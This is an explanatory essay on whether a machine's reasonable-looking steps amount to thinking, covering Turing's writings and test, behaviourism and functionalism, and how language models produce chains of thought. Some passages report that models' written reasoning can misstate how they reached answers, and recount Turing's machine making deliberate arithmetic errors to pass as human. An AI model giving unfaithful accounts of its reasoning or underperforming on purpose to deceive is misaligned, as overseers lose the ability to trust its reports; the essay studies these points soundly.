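# Does performing reasonable steps amount to thinking? Turing's view and the opposing view

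## What is in dispute when a machine's steps look like reasoning?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Many readers have taken from him the broader view that a machine that goes through reasonable steps is thinking. His opponents reply that a machine can give right answers, take the right steps and even explain those steps well without thinking. For a long time the disagreement was mostly about imaginary machines. It now concerns real ones as well, because language models (programs that continue a text one small piece at a time) routinely write a page or more of what looks like reasoning before they answer.

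Most of the issues in dispute arise even in a primary-school sum, 36 + 59. A pupil adds 6 and 9, gets 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. She then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1, and writes 9 in front of the 5. A clerk is given the same sum in a script he cannot read, with a rulebook in his own language. Following the rules, he writes a mark under one pair of marks, puts a stroke at the head of the next column, and finishes with two marks that mean 95 to anyone who knows the script. A machine stores the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, 8,100 entries in all, and prints the entry at row 36, column 59. A language model writes that 6 plus 9 is 15, that it carries the 1, that 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9, and that the answer is therefore 95.

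All four cases give the same answer, and someone who saw only the answers could not tell the pupil from the table. The process, meaning whatever actually produces the answer, is not the same in all four. The pupil and the clerk perform the same operations in the same order, but only the pupil understands that the marks stand for numbers. The machine with the table does no adding, because whoever filled in the table did it already. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, someone who can reason about addition can solve any sum and can quickly learn to add in another number base, so the pupil can go on to 236 + 459, which is not in the table.

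A system's report of how it reached an answer can be wrong for ordinary reasons. A pupil may work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, yet write out the columns because her teacher expects them. Somebody could store a sentence about carrying the one beside each of the 8,100 entries, and the machine would then print a flawless account of a calculation it never performed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mismatch for the same sum. When asked, the company's model Claude reported carrying the 1, but its internal computation had used a different method.

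The last point in dispute is experience. The pupil may feel some effort, and some satisfaction when the 1 goes where it belongs. The clerk has experiences too, probably including boredom, but not the experience of seeing that 36 and 59 make 95. We can't tell from the language model's answer or its written steps whether it has any experiences.

### How a model comes to write steps

A language model works in tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. From a given text the program computes how probable each possible next token is, and picks one. That token joins the end of the text, and the program runs again on the lengthened text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

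S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where M is the model, Sₖ is the text after k rounds, and ⊕ means "with this added at the end". Suppose the text so far ends with "6 plus 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry". The next round yields "1", and from then on that 1 is part of the input to every later round, just as if the user had typed it. The usual name for the text that builds up in this way before the final answer is a chain of thought.

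Only the text passes from one round to the next. The model computes a great deal within each round, but it could recompute all of it from the text, and software that stores these results does so only to save time. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Her memory resets every ten seconds, and she may add one word to the board before each reset. She would write down intermediate results, since otherwise she could never do more than ten seconds' worth of work. But she would leave out whatever she worked out in her head between words, and she might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

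Written steps can help produce an answer and still be a poor report of how it was reached. Levy and colleagues give a numerical example. The Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from the earlier ones. The program needs those earlier numbers to get 42, but a reader who saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" could at best guess the rule that produces it. A program that added 10 to every number it wrote down and subtracted 10 when reading it back would work equally well with 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Levy and colleagues also state without qualification that chains of thought are not faithful, meaning that they do not accurately report what led the model to its answer. The analogies show only that a useful chain can be unfaithful, so experiments are needed to find out how often chains are.

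The words in a chain of thought are part of the model's process, and they also serve as a report of that process to the reader. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a paper on an American law-school admission test, assumes that the written trace shows whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or reached it some other way. The trace can show this only if it is faithful to the process that produced the answer.

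Models first wrote such chains when prompted to. Mitchell recounts how Wei and colleagues at Google put worked examples before a problem, and how later researchers got a similar effect by adding the words "Let's think step by step". Scores on several sets of test problems rose substantially. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Newer models, called reasoning models, write long chains without such prompts because their developers trained them further to do so, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

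The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the training of a first model, R1-Zero, the software had the model attempt each question 16 times. A fixed program checked the final answers, by comparing them with the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases, and rewarded the correct ones. A further reward of equal weight went to attempts that placed the reasoning between the prescribed markers. The software then turned each attempt's reward r into an "advantage",

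A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

and adjusted the model so that attempts with a positive advantage became more probable and the others less. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 are in the right format, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That figure applies to the attempt as a whole, however long the chain, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main problem with the method: a single reward at the end has to supervise a great many tokens. It works remarkably well all the same. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% correct in the course of training, and its chains grew longer although nobody had given it human solutions to copy at this stage.

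However, the training recipe does not reward correct steps. A chain that gives 6 plus 9 as 14, carries the 1 and still reaches the correct answer, 95, earns the full reward. R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese within one chain. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek started from collected examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. So some of R1's resemblance to a person thinking aloud comes from changes made to help readers follow it.

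Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model (3 billion parameters) on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. They then cut its reasoning chains short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40, the chain mattered less after training than before, and on 18 it ended up hardly mattering. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without a chain, and training it to answer directly did produce similar gains on precisely those tasks. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the chains came to matter more, so the result may not extend to large models on hard problems. A little prior training on good chains, or an extra reward for chains that affect the answer, largely fixed the problem.

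Developers have also tried rewarding the steps themselves. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* describes reward models that grade each step separately, and *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for the factual accuracy of each step to the usual reward. But these methods reward correct steps, and a correct step may not show how the model reached its answer. A model that reached 95 by some other route and then wrote out the columns without error would receive the full reward.

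### Four positions on what thinking is

The arguments about the pupil, the clerk, the table and the model come down, more or less, to four positions:

1. Thinking consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, as thinking people do.
2. Such behaviour is good evidence of thinking, which is itself something else.
3. A system thinks if it goes through a process of the right kind, whatever it is made of.
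4. Neither behaviour nor process suffices unless the system also understands what it is doing, or has experiences.

The claim about process can be called the step criterion, though Turing did not use that label. The behavioural criterion is the view that what a system says and does is enough to judge whether it thinks. People who accept it may mean that behaviour defines thinking or only that it is evidence of thinking. Suppose a machine that converses flawlessly turns out to contain a huge lookup table. The discovery changes nothing if behaviour defines thinking, but it may overturn the verdict if behaviour is only evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a case from the philosopher James Moor, in which a machine passes the test and then turns out to have been operated remotely by a human. On the reading given there, Turing meant success in his game to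 raise by degrees our confidence that a machine thinks, which puts him among those who treat behaviour as evidence.

Behaviourism is the older doctrine behind the definition. In its logical form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains, it holds that statements about mental states mean the same as statements about dispositions to behave. "Henry has a toothache" means only that Henry is disposed, other things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw. But a skilled actor can acquire the disposition without the pain, and a determined patient can suppress the moaning. Beliefs are even harder to define this way, because what a belief leads a person to do depends on his other mental states, which the behaviourist had hoped not to mention. Gene, for example, believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. Braddon-Mitchell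 (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, finds a different objection the most convincing. We ordinarily suppose that Brad's jealousy causes his jealous behaviour, but if the jealousy is just the tendency to behave that way, it cannot be the cause, since nothing causes itself.

Functionalism keeps the link between mind and behaviour but also allows for inner states. It defines a mental state by its usual causes, its effects on other mental states and the behaviour that results, whatever the state is made of. Pain, on a deliberately simple version, is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing. Some kind of nerve activity has this role in human beings, but if something in silicon had the same role in a Martian, the Martian would also be in pain. Early functionalists modelled the mind on a computer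 program, as a long list of instructions of the form: if the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ. Functionalism can account for Gene, since it holds that a forecast of rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if they are also in the state of wanting to stay dry. The same encyclopedia entry counts Turing as a forerunner of functionalism, and so places him closer to the step criterion than the entry on his test does.

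The step criterion fits functionalism, but functionalism does not by itself settle the case of the clerk. When the pupil reads "36", her state is linked to counting, to what 36 sweets would look like, and to the knowledge that 36 is less than 59. The clerk's state on seeing the corresponding mark is linked to the rule book and little else. A functionalist may include all those links in the role and deny that the clerk understands the sum. Or she may describe the role narrowly, as adding, in which case the clerk with his book fills it as well as the pupil does. The definition of functionalism leaves open which links to include, and much of the argument about machines is about that choice. Opponents who also require understanding or experience disagree with functionalism more deeply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares a mental state, as the functionalist conceives it, to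 a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice. These opponents deny that a mental state can be defined by its function alone, as a mousetrap can.

### Why one system can get several verdicts

Turing declined to define "think" by the ordinary use of the word because he thought this would turn the question into an opinion poll. His caution was reasonable, because the ordinary words describe different things. Mitchell uses "reasoning" as an umbrella term for deduction, induction, analogy and other systematic ways of solving problems, often in several steps. It normally implies an ability that extends beyond the examples at hand. To say that a machine reasons is therefore largely a claim about its process and how widely that process applies, which can be tested with unfamiliar problems. The pupil seems to have "understanding" and the clerk seems to lack it, although the clerk makes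 no mistake in any step. Consciousness differs from both reasoning and understanding. A dog with an injured paw presumably feels pain without reasoning about sums, and an adult who adds up a bill while thinking about something else may get the total right with hardly any awareness of the steps.

"Thinking" is the loosest of these words, so much depends on how it is defined. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply it to movements from one thought to another, and assume that these can be entirely nonconscious. They then argue that language models, if they think at all, think only by association, roughly as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, and make no inferences. Someone who accepted all this could say that a model thinks, deny that it reasons, and take no position on whether it is conscious. Gottlieb and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about what a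 system is doing directly from what it can do. Seeing requires inference, because the light that reaches the eye is compatible with many arrangements of objects, and the early visual system has to settle on one. Yet nobody thinks that the person who sees performs that inference. Similarly, inference might occur somewhere inside a language model without the model itself performing it.

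## What did Turing say about machines and thinking?

Turing wrote about machines from 1936 until shortly before his death in 1954, and his most relevant texts on whether they can think date from 1952 or earlier. He wrote some of these for mathematicians and others for radio listeners, and his descriptions of his test and its purpose varied somewhat. He discussed the steps a machine takes in remarks spread across these texts, and many of those remarks do not fit the view that readers have attributed to him.

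### The clerk and the paper machine

In 1936, when Turing published *On Computable Numbers*, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated. Turing wanted to prove that machines cannot solve every precisely stated mathematical problem, so he needed an exact account of following a procedure. He began with how a human clerk calculates. According to the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science's *Turing* (2002), his machine was a model of a human being performing a methodical computation. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020) that he spoke of the clerk's "state of mind" and, by analogy, of the machine's.

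The philosopher Jack Copeland explains how these machines work in his edition of Turing's papers, *The Essential Turing* (2004). A machine has an endless tape, divided into squares, and a scanner that views one square at a time. It can erase the symbol on that square, print a new one, move the tape one square left or right, and change its state. One of Turing's own examples prints 0 and 1 in turn for ever, leaving a blank square after each, and needs only four states:

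| State | Scanned square | Operations | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

The states also work as a small memory, because a machine's current state can depend on what it has just scanned. A machine adding 36 and 59 column by column could use one state to record the carried 1 and another to record no carry. Copeland points out that long chains of such operations can compute anything that a computer on the market can. So by 1936 Turing had shown how to break a clerk's calculation into steps that require no judgement. He did not go on to claim that a machine taking those steps is thinking.

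In February 1947, Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Copeland knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. Turing stressed the importance of a machine that could learn from experience and interact with human beings so that, as quoted in FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation*, "it may adapt itself to their standards". He also mentioned that a computer could modify its own programme. Such a machine would end up with instructions that nobody had written for it, whereas the clerk must follow his rule book as he finds it.

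The following year Turing wrote a report for the Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*. By then, people in Britain had been arguing about "electronic brains" for two years. Proudfoot traces the argument to a speech Admiral Mountbatten gave in October 1946. Within days the mathematician Douglas Hartree objected in *The Times* that the phrase credited computers with abilities they did not have. Turing thought the very limited machines in use until about 1940 had misled people. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes his remark that they had "encouraged the belief" that machinery could do only straightforward and perhaps repetitive jobs.

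Proudfoot quotes the last section of the report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", where Turing writes that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if we see little plan in it, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has worked out the rules of its behaviour.

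Turing had described a version of this with chess, using a "paper machine", a person who carries out a written programme with pencil and paper. A and C are rather poor chess players, B works the paper machine, and the moves are passed between two rooms. C plays either A or the paper machine, and may find it "quite difficult to tell" which. Turing said he had done a less idealised version of the experiment. Elsewhere in the report he mentioned the "definite feeling", when playing such a machine, that one's opponent is something alive.

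B does the clerk's job, following a chess programme instead of a rule book. Turing recommended that B be both a mathematician and a chess player, but only so that the work would go fast. B's own opinion of the position doesn't affect the moves. If C later learns the programme and can predict every reply, he will probably stop seeing it as intelligent, although the machine goes through exactly the same steps as before. This makes it harder to attribute to Turing the view that a machine thinks because it takes the right steps.

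### The game of 1950

Turing discussed machine intelligence in a 1947 lecture and a 1948 report, but *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* was the first of these discussions to appear in print. It introduces the imitation game, at first without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) are in one room and an interrogator is in another, and they communicate by typed messages. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. A tries to mislead the interrogator, while B tries to help and can probably do no better than tell the truth. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the part of A. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man and the woman.

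Later in the paper, Turing gave the part of B to a man. Copeland, in *The Essential Turing*, finds it unlikely that the machine must impersonate a woman, as some commentators have concluded from the first version, because Turing spoke in his broadcasts simply of telling a machine from a man. Copeland thinks the first game sets the standard for the second. If interrogators are wrong in four rounds out of ten when a man poses as a woman, a machine posing as a human must fool them at least that often.

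The interrogator may raise any subject but cannot demand a practical demonstration. In Turing's sample exchanges, a witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and finds a checkmate after 15 seconds. The witness also adds 34,957 to 70,764 and, after about half a minute, answers 105,621. The correct total is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. A machine can therefore do well by giving answers that a person might give, even if those answers or the working behind them are wrong.

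Turing at first wanted to allow every kind of machine in the imitation game, including one whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because they had developed it by experiment. He later restricted the game to digital computers, which he explained by comparing them to a clerk who "has no authority to deviate" from his rules. A computer has a store that replaces the clerk's paper and rule book, an executive unit that carries out single operations, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. To make a computer imitate a clerk's work, a programmer asks the clerk how he does it and translates the answer into a table of instructions.

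A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves by jumps from one definite state to another. Turing could therefore narrow his question to whether one particular computer, given enough storage and speed and a suitable programme, could satisfactorily play the part of A in the imitation game, with a man as B.

Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Manchester machine of the time held about 165,000 digits, roughly one six-thousandth of that. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might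 finish the job, which comes to roughly 10⁹ digits. But he thought it better to write a programme that resembled a child's mind and then educate it.

Turing predicted that machines would deceive the interrogator in at least 30 per cent of cases. An interrogator who guessed blindly would be wrong in 50 per cent. *The Essential Turing* records that some commentators have reversed the figure and claimed he predicted deception 70 per cent of the time. The rules compare the machine with the man who poses as a woman and mention no percentage, so 70 per cent is not the pass mark either.

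Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This was consistent with his earlier refusal to settle the question by an opinion poll, because he offered the prediction as a conjecture about what people would come to say and did not use it as a reason for saying that machines think.

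### The broadcasts of 1951 and 1952

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing argued that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. He reasoned that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine, because a programmer can make it work out what answers the other machine would print and then print the same ones. If a brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will therefore behave like a brain. The argument requires that calculation could in principle predict the brain's behaviour, and Turing mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this because of quantum mechanics. The computer would also need enough storage, probably at least a hundred times that of the Manchester computer, and a programme that nobody yet knew how to write.

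Turing repeated his forecast without a percentage, saying that by the end of the century it would probably be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering typed questions. He also raised a doubt that his 1950 paper does not contain in this form. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed computer is completely determined. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or we may really have free will without our behaviour showing it. In the second case, Turing said, even a perfect imitation of a man's behaviour would be "a mere sham", and he did not know how anyone could ever decide between the two possibilities. He therefore allowed that a machine might behave faultlessly and still lack free will.

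In January 1952, the BBC broadcast *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In it, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury questions one hidden contestant at a time and repeats this "quite a number of times". The contestant is sometimes a man, so the jurors cannot simply answer "machine" every time. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. It may pause before it replies and make spelling mistakes.

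Newman supposed that a machine would not stand a chance for a long time "with no questions barred". Turing agreed, and said it would take at least 100 years. Copeland reads this as a forecast of a more substantial success than the one Turing predicted in 1950. The different conditions support this reading, because a machine that fooled three in ten interrogators for five minutes could still fail badly with a jury that had no time limit.

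### A sufficient condition and not a definition

Copeland finds no evidence in the texts that Turing defined thinking, though many writers have credited him with a definition. The strongest evidence against their reading comes from Turing himself. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and asked whether machines might likewise do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection a very strong one, and answered only that we need not worry about it if a machine does play the imitation game satisfactorily.

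A machine might therefore think and still lose, so success is at most a sufficient condition for thinking. Copeland, introducing Turing's paper, compares it to breathing without assistance, which is enough to show that somebody is alive, although a person on a ventilator is alive too. A sufficient condition used as a practical test also differs from a definition, because it only has to hold in the actual world, not in every conceivable case. This difference matters when critics imagine a machine that passes by looking up stored replies.

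In 1952 Turing told Braithwaite and the others that he did not want to define thinking. If he had to, he could probably say no more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He was cautious even about saying that passing his test was enough to show thinking. To avoid begging the question, he proposed to call the machines that passed "Grade A", and he said that whether machines could pass was not the same question as whether they think, though "near enough for our present purpose". In a 1951 talk he had described the problem as getting a machine to imitate a brain, and had called "to think" a shorter but less accurate name for the same thing. At most, then, these texts support the claim that passing is sufficient for thinking, and that claim rests mainly on the 1950 paper.

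### Did he hold that the right steps are enough?

Some passages suggest that Turing believed performing reasonable steps amounts to thinking. In 1950 he wrote that digital computers "can in fact mimic the actions of a human computer very closely", and if a human clerk thinks while calculating, it is reasonable to ask why the machine does not. Turing also considered the use of electricity in both computers and nervous systems a very superficial similarity. He suggested looking instead for "mathematical analogies of function", an idea close to functionalism.

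In 1952 Turing guessed at how the brain might use analogies. Someone who cannot grasp that "not not green" means green may see it at once when he hears that crossing the road twice brings him back to where he started. Turing supposed that the brain uses the same part for two sets of ideas that have the same pattern of logical connections. If some mechanical explanation like this was right, he thought, a digital computer could do the same.

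Turing came closest to describing a machine that reasons step by step in his 1950 paper, where he discussed how to educate a machine. Its builders might give it a complete system of logical inference. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so. It also has on record that everything the teacher says is true. From these two records it derives the order to do its homework, and it is built to carry out any order it derives. Turing added that such a system permits a very large number of steps at every stage. The choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", but doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound. A machine could therefore take one permitted step after another and get nowhere, so being a good reasoner, for Turing, required more than getting each step right.

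Supporters of the step reading can also point to Turing's defence of "the mere working out of consequences from data and general principles", which he made in answer to the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise. He blamed the complaint on the false assumption that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact. People who assume this see no merit in working the consequences out. But a pupil who knows the rules of addition still has to find out that 36 and 59 make 95. Turing was defending the value of such work and its power to surprise, but he did not say that whoever or whatever does it is thinking. Later in the same paper he suggested that intelligent behaviour presumably consists in a slight departure from "the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", and the clerk may not depart from his rules at all.

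Two remarks from the 1952 discussion seem to count more directly against the step reading. Newman observed that one could find a train by the dull method of checking every train in the timetable, and that under Turing's test, if he had understood it properly, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Proudfoot writes that Turing agreed, but in the transcript it is Jefferson who replies, moving on to whether machines can improve with practice, and Turing lets the remark pass. Newman's remark does describe Turing's rules correctly, since the jury never learns how the answers are produced. One may infer that any method is acceptable for passing the test, but Turing might still have had views about what thinking is.

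In the other remark, Turing himself told the others that as soon as one can see cause and effect "working themselves out in the brain", one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. Proudfoot concludes that for Turing no inner state or process constitutes thinking. This goes too far, because Turing was explaining the reaction of a listener he had just imagined, who exclaims that a machine could no doubt do all this but that he wouldn't call it thinking. In 1950 Turing had clearly complained about the same reaction in critics who find a machine's method "really rather base" simply because it is mechanical.

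He also compared the mind to an onion in that paper. We strip off each operation that we can explain mechanically, because we say it isn't part of the real mind. If we eventually reach a skin with nothing in it, "the whole mind is mechanical". Turing did not add that nobody thinks in that case, as he would have had to if he believed that a process stops being thinking once we can explain it.

Turing held only a fairly modest version of the view that performing reasonable steps amounts to thinking. He believed that a machine could do everything the imitation game requires by following mechanical steps, and he saw no reason to think less of the steps for being mechanical. But he never specified which steps would make a process thinking, and the result of his test does not depend on which steps the machine uses.

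### Three readings of the test

The oldest and most common interpretation is that Turing was a behaviourist. Wolfe Mays, a colleague of his at Manchester, called the criterion behaviourist in 1952. The philosopher Ned Block later described the test's underlying conception of intelligence as a disposition to produce sensible verbal responses to any verbal stimuli. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges writes of an operational definition, which fixes a word's meaning by a measuring procedure. The behaviourist interpretation is natural, since the interrogator has only typed words to judge by.

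Proudfoot raises several objections to the behaviourist reading. The game counts the interrogator's mistakes, and he may make one because he is gullible, not because the machine behaved like a person. She adds that a behaviourist could have set the machine a series of tasks, without the deception or the human contestant. This second objection can be answered, because nobody has a list of tasks that covers intelligent conversation, and a human contestant supplies a standard of comparison without one. Her appeal to Turing's 1948 report is harder to answer. If the observer's training matters as much as the object's properties, the object's behaviour alone does not settle whether he will call it intelligent. A behaviourist seeking a definition would also struggle to explain why Turing allowed that a thinking machine could fail the game.

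James Moor defends an inductive interpretation, on which success in Turing's game would give us "good inductive grounds" for attributing thinking to a machine. He argues that we believe other people think because a theory of their inner information processing explains what they do, and that we could come to believe it of a computer in the same way. This fits Turing's comparison of his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner discovers whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". If the examiner can discover this, understanding must be more than giving the answers.

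Someone who wants evidence about a process would normally want to examine it, but Turing's rules forbid this, and Moor's interpretation does not explain why. Examining the machine might not have helped much, because nobody could observe the human thought process to compare it with. Jefferson admitted in 1952 that we know everything about the brain's cells "except how these myriads of cells allow us to think". But Turing did not give this as his reason for hiding the machine.

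Proudfoot proposes that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent. The usual model is colour. On a response-dependent theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. For intelligence, she keeps only the sufficient condition, in line with what Turing wrote. A computer is intelligent, or thinks, if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on the questions. This explains why the game measures the interrogator's response and why it excludes experts on machines. They are not normal observers of intelligence, just as people with jaundiced eyes are not normal observers of white paper. The proposal also makes sense of the phrase "emotional concept".

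The proposal has its own difficulties. In 1948 Turing described what leads us to *regard* something as intelligent, and a person can accept his description while believing that some of us are wrong. Turning it into a theory of what intelligence is requires favoring the average interrogator's judgment over that of the person who has discovered the rules, and Turing never justified this as a matter of principle. His interrogators also have to say which contestant is human, which is a different question from the one in Proudfoot's formula. They might think a machine highly intelligent if it asked for its opponent's age and then recited the day of the week on which he was born, but they would immediately identify it as the machine.

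All three interpretations assume that Turing had a theory of thinking, or at least a principle that justifies the test, and some readers doubt this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers the test "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", a challenge that Turing thought would satisfy the sternest sceptic. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, denies that Turing proposed a test of intelligence at all. He argues that Turing made a technological prediction and used it as a framework for refuting common arguments against intelligent machines, and that Turing was "far too intelligent to propose a test with so many flaws". Proudfoot replies to Sloman that Turing repeatedly called the game a test, and to Dennett that even a conversation-stopper needs some reason why success should count as thinking.

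Her reply to Sloman is correct about the wording. But Turing read parts of the paper aloud to his friend Robin Gandy, with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and Gandy remembered that he intended it "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Gandy thought Turing wanted to persuade people that computers could behave in ways people would have to count as intelligent. An author with that aim needs a test that his opponents will find hard to refuse, and he can leave the definition of thinking to them.

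## Why did Turing hold that performance is enough to judge by?

Answers to objections take up twelve of the twenty-seven pages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by Mays's count in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and that if he had, he would have taken less trouble over other people's fallacies. Readers therefore have to gather his reasons for judging machines by their performance from these replies, several of which answer a particular opponent. He dealt briefly with those who reserve thinking for the immortal soul and those who find thinking machines too dreadful to believe in, because he doubted that either group would be interested in any criterion.

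### Jefferson's sonnet and other people's minds

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson gave the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons in London. In the printed version, *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), he refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could produce a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by throwing symbols together at random. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could only signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

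The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds several ideas run together here. Jefferson may have meant that nobody can be certain a machine thinks without being the machine, that a mind must be aware of itself, or that no intellect can exist without desires and emotions. Turing replied mainly to the idea about certainty, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. However well a machine performs, Jefferson will not agree that it thinks unless he is sure that it has the feelings that go with thinking.
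2. He could be sure of that only by being the machine.
3. He could be sure that another man thinks only by being that man.
4. So if he applies his standard evenly, he must doubt that anyone but himself thinks.
5. He does not doubt it, so he should drop the standard and judge machines, like people, by what they say.

Turing called the position in step 4 solipsist. He wrote that it might be the most logical view to hold, but that it makes communication difficult because each person will believe that only they think. Instead of arguing about this forever, he wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks".

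Mays rejected step 1. Jefferson can hold that each of us is directly aware of his own mental states and still allow that we know other people's indirectly, and he need not claim certainty even about his own mind. Mays also took "felt" to be the key word in Jefferson's demand, and read the demand as a statement about what causes creative people to produce poetry rather than as a standard of proof. John Searle later made a similar point, insisting that the issue is what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it.

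Mays is right that solipsism does not follow. But if indirect knowledge is enough for us to judge that other people think, he needs to explain what evidence it rests on and why a machine could not provide the same. Turing needs only the claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his case, that we might have just as much reason to think that machines think as that other people do.

One traditional account of how we know that other people have minds appeals to analogy. I know from my own case that when I am injured, I feel pain and complain. Other people have bodies like mine, were born and grew up as I did, and complain in the same circumstances, so they probably feel pain too. A machine in the imitation game resembles me only in the words it types.

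Inferring that other people think because their bodies and births resemble mine is a weak induction, because it generalises from a single case to several billion. A single case also cannot show which similarities matter. My thoughts have always gone together with a nervous system made of living cells, but also with a liver. Anyone who says that the cells matter and the liver doesn't is relying on a further theory of what thinking requires, which is what the two sides disagree about. We also can't learn much about particular thoughts from body and birth, since a man under a general anaesthetic has the same body and parents as he had an hour earlier.

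Turing's opponents have a stronger argument when they ask what explains the behaviour. When a woman talks sensibly about grief, the most likely explanation is that she has felt some, since nobody built her to talk as though she had. Turing's machine is built to answer as a person would, which might explain its answers whether or not it feels anything. Mays said that if a machine said it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. We discount an actor's tears for the same reason, so the argument isn't a prejudice against machines. The same typed words can therefore be weaker evidence of thought from a machine than from a person, though this doesn't show that the machine fails to think. How much weaker depends on how fully we can explain the words without supposing any thought.

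Turing conceded that consciousness is mysterious and that trying to locate it involves something of a paradox. He did not think anyone had to solve this mystery before answering the question about the imitation game. If thinking turns out to require emotions, he can accept that too and say that a thinking machine would need them.

### The oral examination

Turing thought Jefferson would accept the imitation game once he saw how much it resembled an oral examination, and he wrote part of one. The witness has composed a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" (Shakespeare's line), and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness correctly says that it wouldn't scan, since the line would be a syllable short. Anyone who had memorised a few facts about metre could have given that answer. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does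 scan, so the witness has to consider the line's meaning and replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

The interrogator now gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, reminds him of Christmas in a way. He then uses the witness's last two answers against him, objecting that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

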